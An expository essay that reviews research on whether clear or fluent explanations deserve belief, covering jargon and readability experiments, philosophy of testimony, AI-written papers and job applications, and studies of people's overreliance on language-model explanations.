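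Later experiments confirmed that neuroscience makes explanations more appealing, but not always that it makes people worse at telling good ones from bad. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues ran four experiments with 385 students in 2015. In the first, irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of good and circular explanations alike. Adding a picture of a brain scan had no further effect. In 2016, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found similar results in other sciences whenever an explanation mentioned smaller parts or more basic processes, so the effect may not be specific to neuroscience. Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments in 2024 and found a mild effect overall. It was stronger for how satisfied people felt than for how convincing they found the argument.

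In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments, with nearly 6,700 participants, that included both circular and sound explanations. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but, under some conditions, more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers assume the technical term stands for a mechanism that would complete an otherwise incomplete explanation.

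For example, "It is warmer in summer because temperatures go up at that time of year" is obviously circular. "It is warmer in summer because of the seasonal component of the insolation cycle" explains no better why the warmth comes and goes, but a reader who doesn't know the word "insolation" (the sunlight that reaches a surface) may assume that it contains the reason. The plain version has no unfamiliar term to support that assumption. An explanation that already states its mechanism has no missing reason for the reader to fill in, which would explain why adding neuroscience did not help the good explanations in the 2008 study.

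### Long words that count against the writer

Hard words don't always impress readers. In 2006, Oppenheimer took personal statements from graduate school applications and replaced many of the words with the longest synonyms he could find. He then asked 71 Stanford students whether they would admit the applicants. The more complicated the wording, the less willing they were, whether the original essay was strong or weak.

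Mechanically replacing words with longer ones also makes prose clumsy, so the students might have been penalising words that didn't quite fit rather than long words. Oppenheimer tried to avoid this problem by comparing two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and by simplifying a wordy dissertation abstract. In both cases, readers thought the writer of the simpler text was more intelligent. But they were judging the writer, and readers can think someone writes badly and still believe what he says.

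In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) studied readers' attitudes to the subject being explained. They gave 650 people three paragraphs, one each on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3-D printing of living tissue. Jargon made the paragraphs harder to process and readers more resistant to persuasion, whereas Cruz and Lombrozo's readers found an explanation more satisfying when it contained technical terms.

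The materials may explain this. Bullock and colleagues' readers read about new technologies, which may already make people uneasy, and the jargon kept them from information that might have reassured them. Cruz and Lombrozo's readers read an explanation with something visibly missing. The two teams also asked different questions, since a reader can be satisfied with an explanation of how a surgical robot works and still not want to be operated on by one.

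Jonas and colleagues found that a "scientific" style raised trust. In this line of research, that style means features such as references and details of method. These can make a text harder to read, but they also let readers see what the researchers did and where to look it up. People who trust a summary more because it includes them may be responding to explicitness, and it would be odd to call that a preference for obscurity.

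### Readable good news and readable bad news

Most of these experiments use a text that argues for one conclusion and test whether ease makes people accept it. In 2012, Rennekamp instead gave people in the role of small investors a company's announcement of its results. Some announcements had good news and others bad, and each had a more and a less readable version. Compared with readers of the less readable version, readers of the more readable one valued the company more highly after good news and less highly after bad news. If readability simply made people warm to whatever they were reading, it should have raised their valuations in both cases.

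A simple model produces this result. Suppose an investor thinks a share is worth $20, and an announcement she fully trusted would raise her estimate to $22 if the news were good or lower it to $18 if it were bad. If she gives a hard-to-read announcement only half that weight, her estimate will move to $21 or $19. If the announcement is made readable, she will give it full weight and her estimate will move to $22 or $18. Rennekamp's explanation is similar. She found that people felt better able to rely on a disclosure they could read easily, without being aware of why.

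Easier wording therefore made investors react more strongly to both good and bad news. This helps them distinguish a company that reports a good year from one that reports a bad year. But Rennekamp varied only the news and the wording, not the truth of the figures, so the result doesn't show that easier wording helps investors detect a dishonest announcement. If investors rely more on what is easy to read, they will also rely more on false claims that are easy to read.

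Scharrer and colleagues describe a similar result for political opinions from Goldberg and Carmichael (2017), who had people rate policies written in simple or complex language. Simple language raised people's ratings of policies they were inclined to favour and lowered their ratings of policies they were inclined to oppose. The simple wording may have made it easier to see which side a policy was on, which let people apply what they already believed. If so, a feeling of ease isn't needed to explain the result.

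### What the reader can check, and whom she blames

Ease and obscurity can both stop a reader from checking an explanation. An obscure explanation is too vague for her to work out what it implies. She can work out what an easy one implies, but she has no particular reason to, especially if, as Nguyen suggests, she takes the feeling of clarity as a sign that she has thought enough. Which does more harm would then depend on the reader and on how she interprets the difficulty.

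Besides the untrained group, Weisberg and colleagues tested 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 people with advanced training in the field. After a term of teaching, the students were as susceptible to the irrelevant brain facts as the untrained group. The experts were not, and they rated the good explanations lower when these included the irrelevant neuroscience, presumably because they could see that it added nothing. As Campbell would have expected, a little knowledge may be enough to recognise the terms but not to notice that they explain nothing.

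Readers may also accept an obscure explanation because they expect it to be deep. In an experiment published in 2012, Eriksson gave 200 people with postgraduate degrees two research abstracts to judge. He added a sentence to one of them containing an equation unrelated to the study. People with degrees in the humanities, social sciences, medicine or education tended to prefer the abstract with the equation, but those trained in mathematics, science or technology did not. The first group had learned to associate equations with serious research and couldn't understand this one well enough to see that it was irrelevant.

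Readers' reactions to a hard text may also depend on what they blame for the difficulty. Oppenheimer's readers blamed the author and thought less of him. Scharrer's readers seem to have blamed the subject and decided to leave the matter to experts. Sperber's disciples, if he is right about them, blame themselves. The same hard sentence could produce all three reactions, so its difficulty alone doesn't determine whether people will believe it.

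Oppenheimer's last experiment gives some support to this. He printed a text with so little toner that it was hard to read, and asked people to rate its author's intelligence. An odd font had lowered such ratings in an earlier experiment, but here people rated the author as more intelligent when the text was faint than when it was printed normally. The printer was so obviously at fault that readers seem to have overcorrected for the difficulty of reading. The experiment was small, and findings about hard-to-read fonts have held up poorly in larger ones, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

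Asking readers to attempt an explanation themselves looks more promising than warning them. Telling students about the easiness effect changed nothing in the video experiment. But when Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to try to explain a phenomenon, those people gave less inflated ratings to poor explanations with jargon and judged their own ability to explain it more accurately. Someone who tries to explain why people misjudge what others know, and gets only as far as "the frontal lobe", notices that she can't complete the explanation.

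## Is clarity a reason to believe an explanation?

If true explanations tend to be clearer than false ones, a reader who can't check an explanation can reasonably treat its clarity as a reason to believe it. How much clarity should count depends on how often the clear explanations she meets are true, and on whether she has a better way to judge them. The evidence suggests that polished writing has always been a weak sign of good content, and AI writing tools are making it weaker.

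### Taking somebody's word for it

A reader who accepts an explanation because somebody gave it is relying on what philosophers call testimony. David Hume thought people trust testimony because experience has taught them that it is usually true. Thomas Reid thought trust comes first, since children believe what adults tell them before they have any such experience.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that speakers can lie, make mistakes, or express themselves badly or ambiguously. For a hearer who has only the speaker's word, clear wording helps only with bad or ambiguous expression, because lies and honest mistakes can also be clear.

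In *Content Preservation* (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge took a position close to Reid's. He argued that a hearer who understands a claim presented as true has a right to accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to. She doesn't need evidence that the speaker is reliable. As Graham (2018) explains in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, believing people must be a reliable way to learn things in normal conditions, but the hearer doesn't have to show that it is. Burge originally added that this right could sometimes be independent of sense experience. He had given up that claim by 2011, but the right itself doesn't depend on it.

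For Burge, a claim has to be intelligible before anyone has a right to accept it, but a lucid statement has no advantage over a clumsy one that the hearer also understands. On this view, a reader who knows nothing about the seasons has a right to believe the plain version of the distance explanation, and she has the same right to believe the jargon version once she has looked up the words.

In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Fricker argues that hearers should not assume without evidence that a speaker is trustworthy, and should monitor speakers for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. But Michaelian, in *In defence of gullibility* (2010), argues from research on lie detection that monitoring is about as reliable as blind trust.

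Careful monitoring could achieve little if most of what people hear is true. To use invented numbers, suppose 90 of every 100 statements a person hears are true. If she believes them all, 90 per cent of her new beliefs are true. Now suppose she monitors the speakers and judges correctly 60 per cent of the time, for true and false statements alike. She accepts 54 true statements and 4 false ones, so 93 per cent of her new beliefs are true. That is a gain of three percentage points, but she has also rejected 36 true statements.

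### Judging the argument or the person

An explanation is partly testimony, but it also contains an argument, which a reader may be able to judge without trusting anyone. Dan Sperber and six colleagues drew a related distinction in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). They argued that people protect themselves from misinformation by checking whether the speaker is competent and honest, and by checking the content against what they already believe. A speaker whom listeners distrust can therefore offer them reasons, and if they find the reasons good, they can accept the conclusion without taking his word for it.

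Most explanations require a reader to judge some things for herself and trust the writer on others. She can check the arithmetic in the driver's average speed, but she has to trust the writer that the driver came home at 40 kilometres an hour. Writing out the steps helps her check the inferences, but it helps much less with checking the facts they rely on. If the driver really came home at 50, the calculation would look just as clear and the arithmetic would still be correct.

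Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what a novice can do when two experts disagree and she doesn't know the subject well enough to tell who is right. He distinguishes two ways an expert's argument might justify her in believing its conclusion. In direct justification, she has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she can't assess the argument, but she infers from how the expert argues that he probably knows more than his rival, so his conclusion is more likely to be right.

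Direct justification is hard for a novice to get because many of an expert's premises are specialist claims. The novice may not understand these claims, and even if she does, she may be unable to tell whether they are true. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* notes that Goldman and the philosophers who followed him therefore focused on judging the experts rather than the issue.

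A novice can still learn something from a debate. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages to answer him. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but Goldman thinks she can reasonably take the pattern as a sign that the first expert knows more. He considers quicker, smoother replies a much weaker sign. They may mean that an expert has already thought these objections through, but they may also mean that he is a practised debater or that a lawyer has coached him. Goldman credits the legal scholar Scott Brewer with the observation that an expert's manner is an especially bad guide where people will pay a lot for a convincing one, as in adversarial trials.

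Other evidence can outweigh how well someone presents a claim. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a man nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has good reason to believe the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold and facing away from the road. He no longer has a reason to believe the descriptions, even though they are just as clear.

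Goldman suggests that novices consider the arguments, but also whether other experts agree, what credentials each expert has, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right. Agreement counts for less when the people who agree have copied one another. If a guru's followers believe whatever he does, a thousand of them add little to his word, and a rumour gains little support from being repeated by four people who all picked it up uncritically. The feeling of ease that comes from repetition has the same problem, since a sentence becomes familiar whether a reader has met it in four independent sources or in four copies of one.

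### When ease is a good sign

People often rely successfully on signs that they couldn't justify. In one experiment, German students were better than American students at saying whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. The American students had heard of both cities, while many of the German students had heard only of San Diego. Newspaper articles mention large cities more often, so having heard of a city is a sign that it is large. The sign fails when a place is famous for some other reason, as Chernobyl is for its nuclear accident.

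Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, ask whether ease can be a sign of truth in the same way. They adopt a theory that Goldman had proposed in 1986, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs often enough. For them, "often enough" means more often than chance, which they take to be half the time. They consider only statements that a person has already encountered, and calculate the chance that an easy one is true with Bayes' theorem:

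p(true | easy) = p(easy | true) × p(true) / [p(easy | true) × p(true) + p(easy | false) × p(false)]

Here p(true) is the share of statements that are true, p(easy | true) is the share of true statements that are easy to process, and p(true | easy) is the share of easy statements that are true. Reber and Unkelbach assume that exposure makes true and false statements equally easy to process. The two "easy" terms on the right of the equation then cancel, so p(true | easy) equals p(true). So if most statements a person has encountered are true, most of the easy ones are true too, and she is justified in believing them.

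On those assumptions, though, how easy a statement feels is no guide to whether it is true. If 70 per cent of the statements are true, then so are 70 per cent of the easy ones and 70 per cent of the hard ones, and she would do just as well by believing the hard ones. Reber and Unkelbach show that believing what feels easy can be reliable, but in their main calculation the reliability comes entirely from the truthfulness of the people around her. They mention that false statements may feel harder because they fit less well with what a person already knows, which would make ease some evidence of truth, but they say that nobody had shown this.

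One of the paper's reviewers showed the reverse case in a calculation printed in a footnote. The reviewer counted every possible statement, not just those a person has met, and supposed that only one in a thousand is true. If a third of the true statements are easy, but only one in a thousand of the false ones, then about a quarter of the easy statements are true. Ease is then an extremely informative sign, because it raises the chance of truth from 0.1 to 25 per cent, yet a person who believed every easy statement would be wrong three times out of four. Cue validity, the strength of the connection between a sign and the truth, therefore measures how much the sign should change someone's mind, not whether she should end up believing the statement.

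Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons for thinking that most statements people encounter are true. There is only one correct figure for the Great Pyramid's present height and countless wrong ones, so the correct figure should come up more often than any particular wrong one. People also mostly say what they believe. As direct evidence, Reber and Unkelbach cite a study that found errors in fewer than 2 per cent of cases in cancer information from Wikipedia and from a professional database.

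Reference works are an unusually favourable sample. Reber and Unkelbach allow an exception to the pyramid argument when one particular falsehood has become established. Popular errors, such as explaining the seasons by Earth's distance from the sun, fit that exception.

Eleven years later, *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, including Reber, 2021) tested whether true statements do feel easier, in five experiments with 712 participants. People rated true statements as easier to read than false ones, and true calculations as easier to read and listen to than false ones. In one experiment, the difference didn't depend on how familiar the statements were. But in a large preregistered replication of the first experiment, the difference appeared only when people knew whether the statements were true.

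People therefore found statements easier to process when they already believed them, whether or not the statements were true. This helps explain how people could come to treat ease as a sign of truth, since they would have learned the connection from statements they could check against their own knowledge. *When Fluency Signals Truth* reports that people also rely on ease more when doing so has worked before. But ease did not indicate whether an unfamiliar claim was true, which is when such a sign would be useful. Someone who believes that distance from the sun causes the seasons would presumably find that explanation easier to read than the correct one.

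### A worked example

Clear explanations could still be true more often than unclear ones if true explanations are easier to write clearly. A writer who understands a subject knows which steps matter, while a writer with gaps in her understanding may become vague when she reaches them.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 70 of every 100 explanations a reader meets are true, and that 80 per cent of the true ones are clear but only 40 per cent of the false ones are. Then 56 true explanations and 12 false ones are clear, so about 82 per cent of the clear explanations are true (56 of 68), compared with about 44 per cent of the unclear ones (14 of 32). If she can't check an explanation, she has good reason to be more confident in a clear one than in an unclear one.

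Now suppose a machine writes the explanations. It is right as often as the human writers, but it makes 95 per cent of its explanations clear, whether they are true or false. Clear and unclear explanations are then both true 70 per cent of the time. The table adds two more cases. In one, half of the explanations come from people and half from the machine, and the reader can't tell which are which. In the other, honest writers are as clear as before, but the false explanations come from people who work hard to make them clear.

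| Who writes | True ones that are clear | False ones that are clear | Chance that a clear one is true | Chance that an unclear one is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 40% | 82% | 44% |
| A machine | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Half people, half machine | 87.5% | 67.5% | 75% | 47% |
| Honest writers and careful deceivers | 80% | 95% | 66% | 90% |

In each row, the effect of clarity on the odds depends on how much more likely a true explanation is to be clear than a false one. When people write, a true explanation is twice as likely to be clear, so clarity doubles the odds of truth from 7:3 to 14:3. When the machine writes, true and false explanations are equally likely to be clear, so the odds stay at 7:3. In the last row, a true explanation is less likely to be clear, so the reader should trust the unclear explanations more. Nguyen faced this situation with well-designed drink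 labels.

Even if clarity doubles the odds that an explanation is true, it won't make a bad source trustworthy. If only 20 of every 100 explanations from a source were true, a clear one would still have only a 33 per cent chance of being true.

The machine's explanations in this example are false no more often than people's, and might even be true more often, but their clarity is no sign that they are true. If 90 per cent of them were true, that record would give a reader excellent reason to believe a clear explanation, and the same reason to believe an unclear one.

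The mixed case affects human writers too. When a person had worked hard to understand something and explain it clearly, a well-informed reader used to be 82 per cent confident in her explanation. That confidence has fallen to 75 per cent because the reader can't tell her work from the machine's.

Relying on clarity can help a reader tell true explanations from false ones, or it can just make her more willing to believe both. On these numbers, a reader who accepted every clear explanation and rejected every unclear one would accept 80 per cent of the true explanations and 40 per cent of the false ones when people write them. Her d′ would be about 1.1, so she would be discriminating between true and false without checking anything. With the machine's explanations, she would accept 95 per cent of both the true and the false ones, and her d′ would be zero.

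### Company reports and fraudulent papers

Two well-known studies of human writing suggest that bad content and hard prose sometimes go together. In one, published in 2008, the accounting researcher Feng Li compared the readability of American companies' annual reports with their earnings. Companies with lower earnings tended to publish longer reports that were harder to read. Among profitable companies, those with easier reports had more persistent profits. Managers may write obscurely to hide a bad year, but a bad year may also take more explaining. Li's result links clear reports to good news, but it doesn't show that they are more honest, because low profits aren't falsehoods.

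In 2016, David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock came closer to comparing true and false claims by studying 253 papers retracted for fraudulent data alongside 253 unretracted papers. The fraudulent papers were less readable and contained more jargon. Markowitz and Hancock suggest that the fraudsters were making their work harder to examine. That would fit Campbell's view that someone defending a falsehood has to be somewhat obscure where evidence would otherwise expose him. However, their sample includes only frauds that had been caught.

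Even a real difference of this kind would help a reader very little, because fraud is rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of every 1,000 papers are fraudulent, and that 60 per cent of fraudulent papers are hard to read, compared with 50 per cent of honest ones. Then 6 fraudulent papers and 495 honest ones are hard to read, so the chance that a hard-to-read paper is fraudulent is about 1.2 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for papers overall.

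### Scientific papers written with AI

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that among scientific preprints written without AI, those with more difficult prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, which the study used as a rough measure of quality. Preprints are papers that researchers post online before a journal has accepted them. The study scored difficulty with the Flesch formula, which uses words per sentence and syllables per word.

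This conflicts with the expectation that clear writing signals good research. But the Flesch formula doesn't distinguish needless obscurity from necessary technical detail. "Deoxyribonucleic acid" makes a sentence score as harder to read, even if every reader of the journal knows the term. Papers with more difficult scores may have them because they had more to report.

To find out which papers had AI help, Kusumegi and colleagues had a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) rewrite abstracts from before 2023, and compared the words that people and the model tended to use. They then looked for the model's vocabulary in later abstracts. The AI-assisted papers had more difficult prose on average. The connection between difficulty and publication was reversed among these papers, with more difficult writing linked to a lower chance of publication.

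The same reversal appeared with other measures of difficulty, such as syllables per word, and with promotional language. It also appeared when Kusumegi and colleagues used reviewers' scores instead of publication, for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference. They conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak work, and that polished writing is no longer a useful sign of how well a researcher knows the subject, because polish now takes no effort.

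The reversal doesn't show that AI made the papers worse. Researchers with weaker results or less time may have left more of the model's wording in place. Reviewers may also have recognised that wording and marked the papers down for it, so the low scores may partly reflect their opinion of AI. The detector covered only abstracts and probably missed authors who had heavily edited the model's text. Kusumegi and colleagues stopped counting publications in June 2024, when some of the preprints were only a few months old, although they allowed for the month and the field. The AI models available to the preprints' authors were also much weaker than today's.

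In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyzed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that in 2024 vocabulary became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler. The Flesch formula combines word length and sentence length into one score, so the score can stay much the same when a text becomes harder in one way and easier in the other.

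Losing polished English as a sign of good work may not be all bad, because it partly reflected where a researcher grew up. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted between 36 and 60 per cent more preprints after they began using AI, depending on the repository. In the biology repository, the increase was 89 per cent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40 per cent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If writing in English had been holding the Asian researchers back, editors who judged papers by their prose would have undervalued good work. AI help makes that mistake less likely, but it also leaves editors with more papers to judge and one less way to sort them.

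### Job applications written with AI

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence proposed that an action can signal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Able people then find the action worthwhile and most others don't, so an employer can learn from it even if it is useless in itself. On this theory, writing could be a sign of ability, but it should stop being one if it becomes easy for everyone.

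Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They had an AI model score the proposals on nine criteria. Five were about how well the worker had tailored the proposal to the job, for example by showing that she had read the details. The other four were general, including whether the proposal was in clear and mostly grammatical English.

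Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailoring highly. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher overall improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her price by $26, when most prices were between $30 and $250. But the general qualities, including clear English, had no measurable value to employers. Galdin and Silbert point out that a worker can write one excellent proposal and paste it into every application, so good prose doesn't show that she put any effort into a particular one.

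Tailoring did show effort. Workers who spent longer between opening the job post and applying wrote more closely tailored proposals, even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications from the same worker. Workers who had spent longer were also more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a top rating.

By the spring of 2024, the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, but the same improvement in a proposal was now worth only about $15, and the score no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time to write, presumably because workers who submitted the tool's draft unchanged kept all of its tailoring.

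To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals from the model. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost work when employers had little except price to choose by. The simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from writing, which was not yet true of the real market.

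Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website's introduction of its AI tool in April 2023. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, based on the keywords that a cover letter shares with the job post. The tool helped workers most if they had previously written the least tailored letters. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52 per cent, starting within a month. It fell further among experienced employers, who may have noticed the change sooner.

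It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, which put them in the same position as the reader in the mixed case, so they discounted everyone's tailoring. Some of the workers who wrote without the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, which Cui and colleagues couldn't observe.

Employers relied more on reputation instead. The correlation between a worker's reputation score on the website and hearing back rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change over the five months they followed in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs workers finished, or what workers were paid. Employers seem to have coped in the short run by relying less on what applicants wrote and more on their past work.

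That switch follows Goldman's advice to look at track records, but it disadvantages anyone who doesn't have one yet. A newcomer can no longer make up for an empty profile with a thoughtful letter. Kusumegi and colleagues fear something similar in science, where editors who can't judge by the writing may rely more on an author's reputation and university. An unknown researcher would then find it harder to get editors to consider a good explanation, even though AI has made it easier for her to write one.

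Tailored letters lost value because employers had been using them as evidence of effort. A reader can use an explicit argument without inferring anything about its author. She can check a calculation whether a teacher spent an hour on it or a machine produced it in a second, but she has to do the checking. A machine can write a wrong explanation in neat, numbered steps as easily as in smooth prose, so the presence of steps is no better a sign of truth.

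## Do explanations from AI systems help people notice the system's errors?

An AI system's explanation may help a reader reject a wrong answer, even if she can't solve the problem herself, because she may be able to follow the reasoning and find the error. But if the reasoning reads well and she can't check it, she may accept a wrong answer that she would otherwise have doubted. Researchers call accepting an AI system's wrong answers overreliance.

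Researchers test this by showing people right and wrong answers from an AI system, with and without explanations, and counting how many of each they accept. People seem to accept more answers when they are given arguments for them. It is much less clear whether explanations make people better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### From translation programs to chatbots

In 2018, Martindale and Carpuat published a pilot study of trust in machine translation. People reacted strongly to clumsy translations but were much less concerned about fluent ones that got the meaning wrong.

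In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI system's recommendations more often when explanations came with them, whether or not the recommendations were right. Explanations from AI systems of that period mostly marked which parts of the input had mattered, such as particular words, whereas language models write paragraphs of argument. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues reported that people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

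Kim and colleagues tested language models' explanations on general-knowledge questions. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that the explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or was inconsistent. An inconsistency gives even a reader who knows nothing about the subject something to check.

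### Exam problems that readers can't solve

Palod and colleagues tested which kinds of explanation mislead people who can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants had studied these subjects, but most of the problems were too hard for them.

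Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. Four of the eight answers were right. The participant judged each one right or wrong, and every misjudgement cost her 25 cents of a two-dollar bonus. There were five groups of 25 people:

- One group saw only the answer.
- One saw a short argument that the answer was right. Another model, DeepSeek V3, had written it afterwards, which makes it a post-hoc explanation.
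- One saw R1's reasoning trace, the intermediate text itself, which need not show what actually produced the answer.
- One saw a summary of the trace, which is roughly what the large AI companies show their users.
- One saw reasons why the answer might be right, followed by reasons why it might be wrong.

The first two columns of figures below are the published acceptance rates. The values of d′ and c follow from them.

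| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because people who read them accept more answers, right or wrong. They think only arguments both for and against an answer made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

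The table doesn't fit that conclusion well. With the reasoning trace, acceptance rose by about 15 points for right answers and didn't rise for wrong ones. d′ was more than three times as high as with no explanation, and slightly higher than with arguments on both sides. With the one-sided argument, acceptance rose by 14 points for right answers and 4 for wrong ones. The lower values of c show that both groups became more accepting, so the explanations were persuasive, but they also seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

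The paper's own main measure, "false trust", gives a similar result. This is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. All four kinds of explanation lowered it, from 47.3 per cent with no explanation to between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent. Palod and colleagues acknowledge that false trust was highest with no explanation, and attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to the five groups at random, so knowledge should have been about equally limited in each.

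The case for showing arguments on both sides is stronger if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. People accepted 46.9 per cent of wrong answers after reading both sides, compared with 58.0 per cent after reading only the argument in favour. But compared with the trace, arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so they made people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

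Such caution helps less when the AI is usually right. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time instead of half, and people's acceptance rates stayed the same, readers of the trace would judge about 72 per cent of answers correctly and readers of both sides about 66 per cent. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90 per cent correctly.

### How much 25 people per group can settle

Each group had 25 people who made eight judgements each, which gave only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the share of wrong answers that people accepted overlap a great deal, at 44 to 64 per cent with no explanation and 37 to 57 per cent with explanations of both sides.

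The difference in d′ between the trace and no explanation is 0.42. Treating all the judgements as independent gives a rough 95 per cent interval of −0.1 to 0.9. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other and four of each person's eight problems were the same for everyone. Even if the judgements were independent, an experiment would need about 80 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

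The significance tests in the paper's appendix compare each group only with the group that read both sides, so they don't test whether a trace or a one-sided argument is better or worse than no explanation. Two of the twelve tests on people's judgements gave a p-value below .05. People with no explanation judged fewer answers correctly than people who read both sides (p = .032), and people who read only the argument in favour accepted more wrong answers than people who read both sides (p = .017). In the paper's simpler comparisons of the same pairs, both confidence intervals are consistent with no difference.

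So the experiment can't establish that one-sided explanations inform readers, but it gives little support to the claim that they don't.

### When people say an explanation helped

After judging each answer, people who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached that answer. For the reasoning trace, the published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts.

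| Did the trace help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| No | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people said the trace had helped them, they accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ about 0.2). They were much better at telling them apart when they said the trace hadn't helped (d′ about 0.8). Nguyen's hypothesis about the feeling of understanding would predict this result.

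But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer. Someone who had found a mistake in the trace would be unlikely to say it had helped her understand, so some of the low ratings in the table may come from people who rejected an answer and then marked down the reasoning. To test whether feeling that they understand affects people's judgement, researchers would have to ask about understanding first, or find a way to change the feeling without changing the content.

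The ratings also had little to do with how the model reached its answer. People found the one-sided argument helpful 83 per cent of the time and the trace only 56.5 per cent, even though a different model wrote the argument after the answer was produced.

### Arguments on both sides

Si and colleagues tested two-sided explanations earlier, in the 2024 fact-checking paper *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. People who checked claims with a language model's explanations were faster than people who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing them a case for and a case against each claim reduced this overreliance, but didn't make them significantly more accurate than people who used the search engine.

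A case against an answer could help readers by pointing to an actual mistake or, if it doesn't identify one, by giving them a small sign that the answer is right. Palod and colleagues print one example, a calculus problem that the AI had solved correctly. The case against its answer lists possible slips, such as forgetting to halve a result, but identifies none in the solution. A careful reader could notice that the objections are all hypothetical, but a less careful one might see mathematics on both sides and give them equal weight.

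People seem to settle between their own judgment and the AI's argument on questions they could have answered alone. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from two common-sense tests, one about social situations and one about everyday facts. For each question, they had the language model GPT-4o argue that the correct answer was plausible and that it was implausible, and do the same for one wrong answer. They then collected 3,000 ratings of the answers' plausibility, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

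| Arguments shown | Social: correct | Social: wrong | Gap | Everyday: correct | Everyday: wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| For and against | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Every kind of argument, including arguments on both sides, narrowed the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer was "bedroom", and GPT-4o's argument against it was that the bedroom is a communal space in many households. Most people would never have thought of this objection, and they were better off not seeing it.

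People rated a correct answer lower when it came with an argument in its favor. Palta and colleagues suggest that listeners expect a speaker to say no more than necessary. When someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", listeners may infer that it is only plausible.

These results call for caution because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so participants weren't randomly assigned to the groups. The narrower gap is also not all error, because the wrong answers are less likely rather than false. For example, a dropped glass usually breaks, but it may bounce if it lands on a rubber mat, so a reader who hadn't thought of the mat might be right to raise her rating of "bounces".

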